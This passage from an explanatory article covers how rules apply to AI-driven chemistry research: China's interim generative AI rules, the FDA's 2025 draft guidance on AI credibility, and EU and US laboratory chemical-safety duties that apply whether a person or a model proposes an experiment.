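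According to da Silva and colleagues, China's interim rules on generative AI services also exclude scientific research. They see a gap in governance and suggest that researchers register a model's design, training data and validation plan before high-stakes projects. Registration would make the model easier to check, but it wouldn't explain why the model made a particular recommendation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. The FDA asks companies to show that a model is credible for its intended use, and to provide more evidence when the risk is greater. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to a search for better ways to make candidate medicines.

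Workplace safety law more directly affects what must happen before an experiment. The EU's Chemical Agents Directive requires employers to assess the risks of any new activity involving hazardous chemicals and put the necessary precautions in place before it begins. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard requires employers to have a written chemical hygiene plan that states when an operation needs prior approval. These duties are the same whether a person or a model proposed the experiment.

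The US standard also requires the employer to assume that a by-product made in the laboratory is hazardous if its composition is unknown. A robot that searches for unexpected reactions could produce such by-products regularly, and the laboratory would have to treat them as hazardous until somebody identified them.
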